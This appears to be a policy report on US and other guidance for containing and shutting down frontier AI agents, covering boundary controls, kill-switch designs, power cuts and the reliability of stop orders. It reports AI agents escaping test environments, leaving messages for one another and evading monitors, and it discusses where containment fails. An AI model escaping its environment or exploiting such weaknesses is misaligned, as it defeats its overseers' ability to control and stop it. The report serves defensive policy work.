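CISA's newest guidance uses "containment" in the older cybersecurity sense of limiting an intrusion. *How to Slow Down Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (Hale, 2026) reported that by November CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) described the resulting advice for defenders on December 3. That advice would have been useful to Hugging Face, but it does not tell a developer how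 to keep its own model from escaping.

### What changed after the July breach

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the first federal guidance written mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. CyberScoop called them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

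The agencies introduced the term "control incident" for a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from anyone and that breaks the operator's limits or weakens human oversight. Such an incident can happen in development, testing or use, even if it affects no outsider. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify under this definition, whereas H.R. 9917 leaves room for dispute over structured testing. A jailbreak like the one in June would not qualify, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker directs.

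Several of the technical recommendations address weaknesses that OpenAI's agents exploited:

- Give agents only the access they need, and limit their network connections to an approved list where possible.
- Send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Use disposable machines where possible, and restrict agents' communication with one another.
- Find and restrict the places where agents could leave messages, copy model weights or run a model unobserved.
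- Build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity".

The agencies also tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security. This is the right assumption after July, and it means developers can't rely on a single barrier, even one that performed well in its last test.

The practices also say developers should write policies on when to take a model or test offline, and senior executives should understand the risks before deciding to pause or restart a project, Johnson reported. Developers should run drills and invite outside auditors to assess their controls. The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to do almost exactly that, because there was too much data for people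 to read.

This is far more useful to an engineer than MANAGE 2.4, but it doesn't define the words that matter most in an emergency, such as "rapidly", which could mean ten seconds or an hour. The agencies recommend scoring the severity of incidents but leave a common scoring method to future work, so two companies could rate the same escape differently. A developer can also avoid using an approved list or disposable machines by deciding that they are not possible.

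The practices are also written for a narrow audience. Parnes (2026) argued in an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, but that helps only after someone has identified the developer, which took days in July.

Australia's cybersecurity agency issued similar advice on November 12. *Securing AI testing environments* tells organizations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk.

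| US document | Status | Main audience | Closest match to shutdown or containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final, 2023; under revision | Any organization using AI | Mechanisms to deactivate a system |
| SP 800-53 | Final, 2020; updated since | Federal agencies | Network boundaries, least privilege, power switches |
| AI overlays | Discussion draft, January 2026 | Organizations using or developing AI | Least privilege for agents, protection against exfiltration |
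| AI 800-1 on misuse | Second draft, January 2025 | Developers | Protection of model weights from theft |
| Principles for operational technology | Final, December 2025 | Infrastructure operators | Fail-safes and human control |
| October practices | Version 1.0, 2026 | Organizations training or testing agents | Approved connections, monitored gateways, ways to terminate agents |

### Would Congress require better standards?

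The 2020 law did not call for a NIST standard on shutdown or containment, and H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, apparently would not either. In *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, the House Science Committee says the bill would improve how the government identifies AI risks and coordinates with industry, and would promote secure AI. The committee's summary does not mention deactivation, test environments or a new duty for NIST.

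The shutdown standards in H.R. 9917 would be voluntary, and no bill now before Congress is known to require a federal standards body to write a containment standard. A law could do so by giving NIST a deadline to turn the October practices into measurable requirements, but it would also need a separate provision making compliance mandatory.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Contracts are the most direct way to make such standards binding. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contractors that hold certain sensitive information have had to follow SP 800-171, a set of requirements derived from SP 800-53. The Pentagon began phasing in a certification program in November 2025 because many contractors had promised to comply without doing so. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 also directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI suppliers, but that provision mainly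 covers theft, tampering and supply chains. No known federal contract clause requires a frontier developer to follow the October practices.

Lawmakers can also refer to a standard in a statute or regulation, as federal law does with SP 800-53 for agencies. Texas's AI law gives a company a defense if the company finds a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. Because the supplement covers deactivation, a company that wanted the defense would have some reason to write down its criteria for deactivation. But the Texas law mostly prohibits deliberate abuses, so a case would rarely depend on whether a company could turn a model off.

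California's SB 53 may matter more to frontier developers. It requires them to describe in their published safety frameworks how they incorporate national standards, and to comply with those frameworks. If a developer committed to the October practices in its framework and then ignored them, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. No such case is publicly known. A developer could avoid that risk by saying only that it "considers" the practices.

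Auditors can hold companies to federal guidance even when no law requires them to follow it. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalog that companies use to organize audits, has a control closely modeled on MANAGE 2.4. The control, *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, requires a company to define the criteria for deactivating a system and name the people responsible. An auditor could therefore fail a company that had never decided who may turn its model off. This is the clearest case so far in which a company can fail an audit over federal deactivation guidance, but it applies only to companies that chose to be audited. The auditors hired under the White House accord could use the October practices in the same way if companies adopt those practices in their January standards.

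The last route is a negligence suit, in which a court decides whether a company took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done, but the court need not treat it as decisive. KPMG (2026) expected that another voluntary NIST document, a draft guide to AI cybersecurity, could become a benchmark of diligence for regulators and others. A company can also be found negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tugs had none.

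A developer that ignored the federal advice published in October would have trouble explaining why if its agent escaped today. Hugging Face could not rely on that advice for the July breach, which happened before it was published, but it could cite SP 800-53, which had recommended tight network boundaries for years. No court is known to have used any of these documents to find an AI developer negligent over deactivation or containment.

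### One boundary control, applied to a test environment

A binding containment rule might look like SC-7, the boundary protection control in SP 800-53. Suppose a company tests a hacking agent on 200 machines. Each machine needs to reach the server that runs the model, an internal store of software packages, and a server that grades the results. The package store fetches updates from one outside address.

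| Part of SC-7 | What it would require here | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Base control | Monitor and control traffic at the outer boundary and at key internal connections; reach outside networks only through managed gateways | Which internal connections are "key" |
| SC-7(5), deny by default | Block every connection that is not on an approved list | Whether the rule covers traffic inside the environment or only at its gateways |
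| SC-7(8), proxy servers | Send chosen outbound traffic through a server that authenticates it | Which traffic and which destinations |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Prevent information from leaving without permission, and test this | How often to test |
| SC-7(18), fail secure | Keep the boundary closed if a gateway breaks down | How to design it |
| SC-7(20), dynamic isolation | Be able to cut chosen machines off from the rest | Which machines, and how fast |

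If the company applied the deny-by-default rule to the whole environment, it would approve three connections from each of the 200 test machines, or 600 in total, plus one from the package store to its outside source. It would block all direct traffic among the test machines, which could otherwise form 19,900 pairs. If it applied the rule only at the gateways, the agents could still communicate freely with one another.

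The strict version of SC-7 would probably have made the July breach much harder. The service that OpenAI's machines shared would still have had its flaws, but an agent that took over the package store could have reached only the one approved address. This works only if the approved list is short. If the list had included Hugging Face, which a developer might want for downloading models, the agents would have had a permitted route to their target. The agents could also have left messages for one another in the package store, so the company would still need to monitor it.

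The company could claim to meet the moderate baseline without following all of these rules. That baseline includes the deny-by-default and proxy rules, but the fail-secure rule is only in the high baseline, and the exfiltration and dynamic isolation rules are in neither. NIST's January draft would add the exfiltration rule for predictive AI, but only once a model is in use or under maintenance. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training, which would be unsafe to assume for a frontier agent.

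Even so, an outside assessor could check most of these requirements. NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, lists the records to examine, the people to interview and the mechanisms to test for each control. For example, an assessor could compare the approved list with the gateway's settings, then attempt a forbidden connection from a test machine and see whether it fails.

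## What an infrastructure team could build and test from these texts

The AI Kill Switch Act lists what an off switch for an AI system would have to do, and NIST offers useful security advice, but none of the main federal texts gives an engineering team enough detail to build the switch and know whether it passed. The team would have to choose its own time limit, reliability target and test schedule.

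In this table, "NIST guidance" means the AI Risk Management Framework and the October practices that NIST wrote with NSA and CISA.

| Question | June letter to Anthropic | H.R. 9917 (pending) | White House accord | NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Yes: two named models | Yes: cost and revenue thresholds | Partly: the signers' frontier models | Partly: any AI system, or highly capable agents |
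| Which action? | Yes: block unlicensed foreign access | Yes: four kinds of stop | No | Partly: deactivate a system, terminate an agent's activity |
| How fast? | Yes: immediately | Partly: confirm "as soon as practicable" | No | Partly: "rapidly" |
| How reliably? | No | No | No | No |
| How often tested? | No | No | No | Partly: regular reviews and drills, at no set interval |
| Who may give the order? | Yes: commerce secretary | Yes: homeland security secretary | No | Partly: the company decides |
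| What proves compliance? | No | Partly: audit or inspection, with no pass mark | Partly: an outside auditor's assessment | Partly: records and outside assessment |
| How is service restored? | Partly: after "appropriate safeguards" | No | No | Partly: the company sets its own criteria |

A team could start from H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives draft, because its four stops, such as stopping inference or suspending one account, translate fairly directly into software commands. The team would have to guess how quickly each command must work, because the draft requires a company to act as soon as practicable. A company that takes four hours to stop a model because its engineers have to log in to each data center separately could argue that it met this standard. A competitor that had paid for a faster control would have to stop its model sooner.

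The bill does not require any test before an emergency. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an executive order California Governor Newsom signed on September 18 does call for work on a frontier-model kill switch and for periodic tests of it.

### Where a system can be stopped

Of the shutdown levels that Feldgoise and colleagues described, the main ones for a model that customers use over the internet are the application, the model service, the cloud, the chip and the power supply.

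The application is the software that a customer or an agent uses, and the company that runs it can turn it off. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works at this level. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account, and the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A hospital that stopped a faulty scheduling agent this way would lose its scheduling tool, but the model's other customers would not be affected.

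The model service is the interface and the machines behind it. The developer usually controls these, although a cloud company may run its own copies. Against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues also suggest blocking the agent's scaffolding, or "harness". Turning off the whole service breaks every product built on the model, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

A cloud company can suspend a developer's account, disconnect its machines or close its network connections. This could stop a model whose developer refuses to shut it down, but it would also take down anything else the developer runs on that account, perhaps including logs that investigators need. The model may also keep running at other sites, because the spare capacity that covers for a failed site would also cover for one that was shut down deliberately.

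A data center operator can disconnect a single chip and leave its neighbors running, but may not know what each chip is doing, because one model can use several chips and move between machines. Without the developer's or cloud company's records to find the right chips, a technician might have to disconnect a whole room.

### Chips that need a license to run

A government or manufacturer could also stop chips remotely if the chips were designed to allow it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating license. The issuer could stop a chip by refusing to renew its license, without help from the developer or the data center.

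The speed of such a stop would depend on how long each license lasted. If licenses lasted 24 hours and chips renewed them at evenly spread times, refusing all renewals would stop half of the chips after 12 hours and the last one after 24. With five-minute licenses, every chip would stop within five minutes, but any longer outage of the licensing service would also stop every chip.

Versions of the technology already exist, Axios reported, but the think tank thought they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also wanted countries with access to advanced AI chips to coordinate so that every chip had the mechanism. Even then, replacing the chips already in use would take years. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has also called for kill switches in AI hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. None of the federal texts in the table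 requires or recommends such a switch.

### Cutting the electricity

Officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. The paper places a power cut last among six escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

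| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | No one is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect from networks and revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | Staff do not know about every account and credential |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
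| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, data center landlords | Many private parties have to act, under legal powers that are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running |

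The white paper considers only systems running on hardware that officials can identify, and a capable AI system might evade some of these steps.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in emergencies of moderate severity, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened, and the developer could turn the model off in a minor incident. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines.

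H.R. 9917 would probably not help in that case. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent, so DHS could not send it an order. DHS might be able to send one to the original developer, but that company could not stop the agent.

Federal electricity law offers little more because Congress wrote it to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order emergency generation and delivery of electricity, for example during a shortage. Another section, which Congress added in 2015, lets the secretary order measures after the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack on the grid. The measures must protect or restore the grid, so an AI agent's attack on power plants might qualify, but an attack on banks probably would not.

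State rules generally let utilities disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous equipment, and often require notice. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explained that these rules were not written for the emergency disconnection of a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away.

Texas has come closest to requiring the necessary equipment. A 2025 state law makes many new large electricity users, including data centers, install equipment that lets the grid operator or utility curtail their supply when a power shortage forces the grid to cut customers off. The same equipment could work in an AI emergency, but the law provides for its use in a power shortage.

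If private companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route. The government would have to find the building, identify who controls it and persuade a judge. The search alone could take a long time, because the building could be one of many small sites that officials don't know about.

A utility could also obey the order without stopping a data center, because data centers have batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast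 data centers to run on generators in July 2026 so that residents would have more power for air conditioning.

An official who wanted the computers off would therefore also need someone at the data center to stop the generators. Anyone willing to do that could probably shut down the computers directly, so cutting the grid supply would add little. Cutting it might help over time if the operator refused to cooperate, because the generators would eventually run out of fuel and the government could try to block deliveries.

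Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This criticism partly applies to H.R. 9917, which names the official who decides and gives the company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but sets no time limit for stopping the model. Still, the bill would require large companies to maintain the means of stopping a model, which is a substantial part of carrying out an order. The criticism is stronger for electricity, because the bill does not mention power supplies.

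### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI gave a specific figure for its own shutdown capability after a failure on September 20, when one of its agents reached the internet from a training environment. Stan reported that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

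OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every inference job on the company's research infrastructure, including the jobs that train and test agents. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and if the system goes down, the models' output also stops. If it had been working on September 20 and the employee had decided to end the run as soon as the alert was acknowledged, the agent would have stopped about 16 minutes after it first got through, instead of more than two and a half hours later.

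The 35-second halt begins only after someone has decided to act, and noticing a problem can take much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An alert that took the full 30 minutes would take about fifty times as long as the halt. OpenAI also said the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, so watching 10,000 busy chips would take the equivalent of another 2,000.

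A monitor can also miss the problem altogether. Axios reported on tests in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. Cutting halt time from 35 seconds to 10 would not help in the cases the monitor missed.

If an agent has started a program on another company's server, that program can keep running after the model is halted. Engineers would therefore need to stop inference, revoke the agent's credentials, and trace what the agent had started.

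OpenAI also published safeguards for research, staff use and public release in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reported that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This kind of control failed in September, so OpenAI needs to keep testing it.

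An outside auditor could check much of this directly, for example by trying to open an internet connection from a training machine, or by choosing a running job without warning and timing how long it takes to stop. The results would be better evidence than a certificate that the company has a shutdown policy. But no federal text requires OpenAI to keep these measures or other developers to match them.

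### What a measurable rule looks like

Federal rules for offshore oil and gas platforms show that a usable shutdown requirement can be short. After an emergency shutdown signal, a safety valve at the top of the well must generally close within 45 seconds. A second valve, inside the well, must close within two minutes of the first. Operators must test electronic shutdown systems at least once every three months, with no more than 120 days between tests. An inspector can check these requirements with a stopwatch and the operator's records.

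Industrial standards add reliability targets. Under IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, engineers estimate how dangerous a failure would be and then choose a "safety integrity level". For a system that seldom has to act, level 2 requires that it fail on average less than once in every 100 times it is needed, and level 3 less than once in every 1,000.

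US stock exchanges have a measurable rule for when to stop and restart trading. Their market-wide circuit breakers halt trading on all exchanges for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000, traders would know by the next morning that the thresholds were 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The exchanges also hold tests, and designated trading firms must take part at least once a year.

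AI incidents are harder to measure than a share index. No single number shows that an agent has started pursuing the wrong goal, so a person will often have to judge. But some events are clear enough for an automatic rule. For example, a company could stop a training job whenever one of its machines connects to an address that is not on the approved list, and leave more ambiguous behavior to its staff.

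A rule for a model that customers use over the internet might look like this. The figures are only illustrative:

- After a verified order, inference stops at every site within 60 seconds.
- The stop works at each site at least 999 times in 1,000.
- The company tests each site every month and after any change to the stop software.
- Each site sends automatic records to an outside auditor showing when inference ended.
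- After a named engineer confirms that the cause is fixed, the company restores 1% of traffic first and adds more as the model behaves normally.

A rule like this would settle most of the questions in the first table, and an infrastructure team could start designing for it the same week. Regulators would still have to decide who gives the order and which models the rule covers. They might also want different time limits for agents that can run commands and chatbots that can only write text.

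### Why reliability matters across 20 sites

A large AI service runs at many sites, so a switch that seems reliable at each site can be unreliable overall. Suppose a model runs at 20 sites, each site obeys a stop order with a probability of 0.99, and the sites fail independently. The probability that all 20 stop is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82, so nearly one order in five would leave the model running somewhere. If the probability per site were 0.999, this would fall to roughly one order in fifty.

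Missing a single machine can cause serious harm. In August 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The firm sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

However, sites that share software will not fail independently. One bug in a shared update could disable all 20 switches at once, which independent failures would almost never do. A team could reduce that danger by adding a second way to stop each site, such as a network cut controlled by different staff using different software. If each method worked with probability 0.99 and the two failed independently, both would fail at a given site once in 10,000 orders. All 20 sites would then stop with probability of about 0.998.

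Testing more often also helps, because a broken switch can go unnoticed until someone tries to use it. Engineers estimate the average chance that a rarely used safety device will fail when needed as roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. They divide by two because a failure happens, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose each site's switch develops a hidden fault once every 50 years, so λ is 0.02 a year. With yearly tests, the chance of failure is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. With monthly tests, it is about 0.0008. For 20 independent sites, the probability that all of them stop would rise from 0.82 to 0.98 from this change alone.

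The formula comes from equipment that wears out, such as valves. Software more often breaks because someone changed it or something it depends on, so a company that updates its systems every day should also test the switch after relevant updates.

To show with 95% confidence that a switch works at least 99% of the time, a company would need about 299 successful tests in a row, or about 2,995 to show 99.9%. If it tested all 20 sites every week and could treat the switches as identical, it would complete 299 tests in 15 weeks and 2,995 in almost three years. DHS therefore could not expect a company to prove 99.9% reliability within the 90 days that H.R. 9917 gives the department to write rules, unless the company tested much more often.

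A team can run these tests without interrupting the service. It can move users away from one site, stop the model there, check that no copy is still running, and bring the site back before testing the next one. Testing one site at a time would not show whether an order can reach all 20 sites at once. To test that, the team could send a practice order to every site and have each one confirm that it would have stopped.

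### Would a required switch be a danger in itself?

Critics of H.R. 9917 worry that attackers could use a mandatory switch to take down a model that hospitals, banks and other businesses depend on. They can point to a precedent in wiretapping. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had reached some of the companies' systems for handling those wiretaps.

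Attackers have also targeted industrial shutdown systems. In 2017, hackers installed malware, later called Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to discover the attack. According to the manufacturer, workers had left a physical key on the controllers in a position that allowed remote reprogramming. Engineers usually concluded that safety controllers needed better protection, since a plant without them would be more dangerous.

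The same reply works for much of H.R. 9917. Large developers already have ways to turn off their models, as Anthropic showed in June, and an attacker who took over those controls could cause an outage today. An attacker who hacked a shutdown switch would also gain less than one who hacked a wiretap system, because stopping a model does not reveal its users' conversations. A badly timed outage could still do a lot of damage.

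The objection is more persuasive when somebody other than the operator holds the switch, an arrangement H.R. 9917 would not require. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued against building kill switches into chips, calling them a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose such rules, because foreign customers may not want chips that Washington could turn off. But a stolen key for a chip licensing system could disable the machines of many unrelated companies, and a flaw in the hardware would be hard to repair after the chips were sold.

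An attacker who could not break into a developer's network might instead forge a government order, for example by sending the developer's duty officer a convincing fake letter from the homeland security secretary. H.R. 9917 does not explain how a company should verify an order. The company could agree on a digital signature with DHS in advance, or call back on a known number, but either check has to work at any hour.

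An infrastructure team could require two people at the company to approve a stop. This makes it harder for one hacked account or angry employee to shut down the service, but it can slow a real emergency stop. Suppose each authorized person is available within a minute 95% of the time. If the company needs two particular people, both will be available about 90% of the time. If any two out of four can approve, at least two will be available more than 99.9% of the time. The company would have four accounts to protect instead of two, though an attacker would still need to take over two of them.

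Even a perfectly secure shutdown switch could harm people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a sudden shutdown could disrupt a company's operations unless it had another model ready to take over. Businesses already face this risk because models can go offline through technical faults or, as in June, under existing law. A published rule could help hospitals and other important users plan for the risk by specifying what notice and fallback to expect.

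A fallback needs enough capacity. If a model that handles 40% of all requests went offline and its users moved to competing models, those models would suddenly receive 67% more requests. Some would slow down or fail, so a hospital might need a reserved share of another model's capacity or a procedure that staff can follow without AI. H.R. 9917 does not specify who should pay for either.

Engineers would also have to decide what happens when the switch breaks. OpenAI's choice to stop all output if Control Room goes down makes sense for research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and computing. For a model that helps hospital staff check prescriptions, the same choice would let an attacker cause an outage by disabling the control system. The hospital might do better with a switch that keeps the model running for a few minutes after losing contact, while staff investigate and move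 to a backup. That delay could be too long for an agent with hacking skills.
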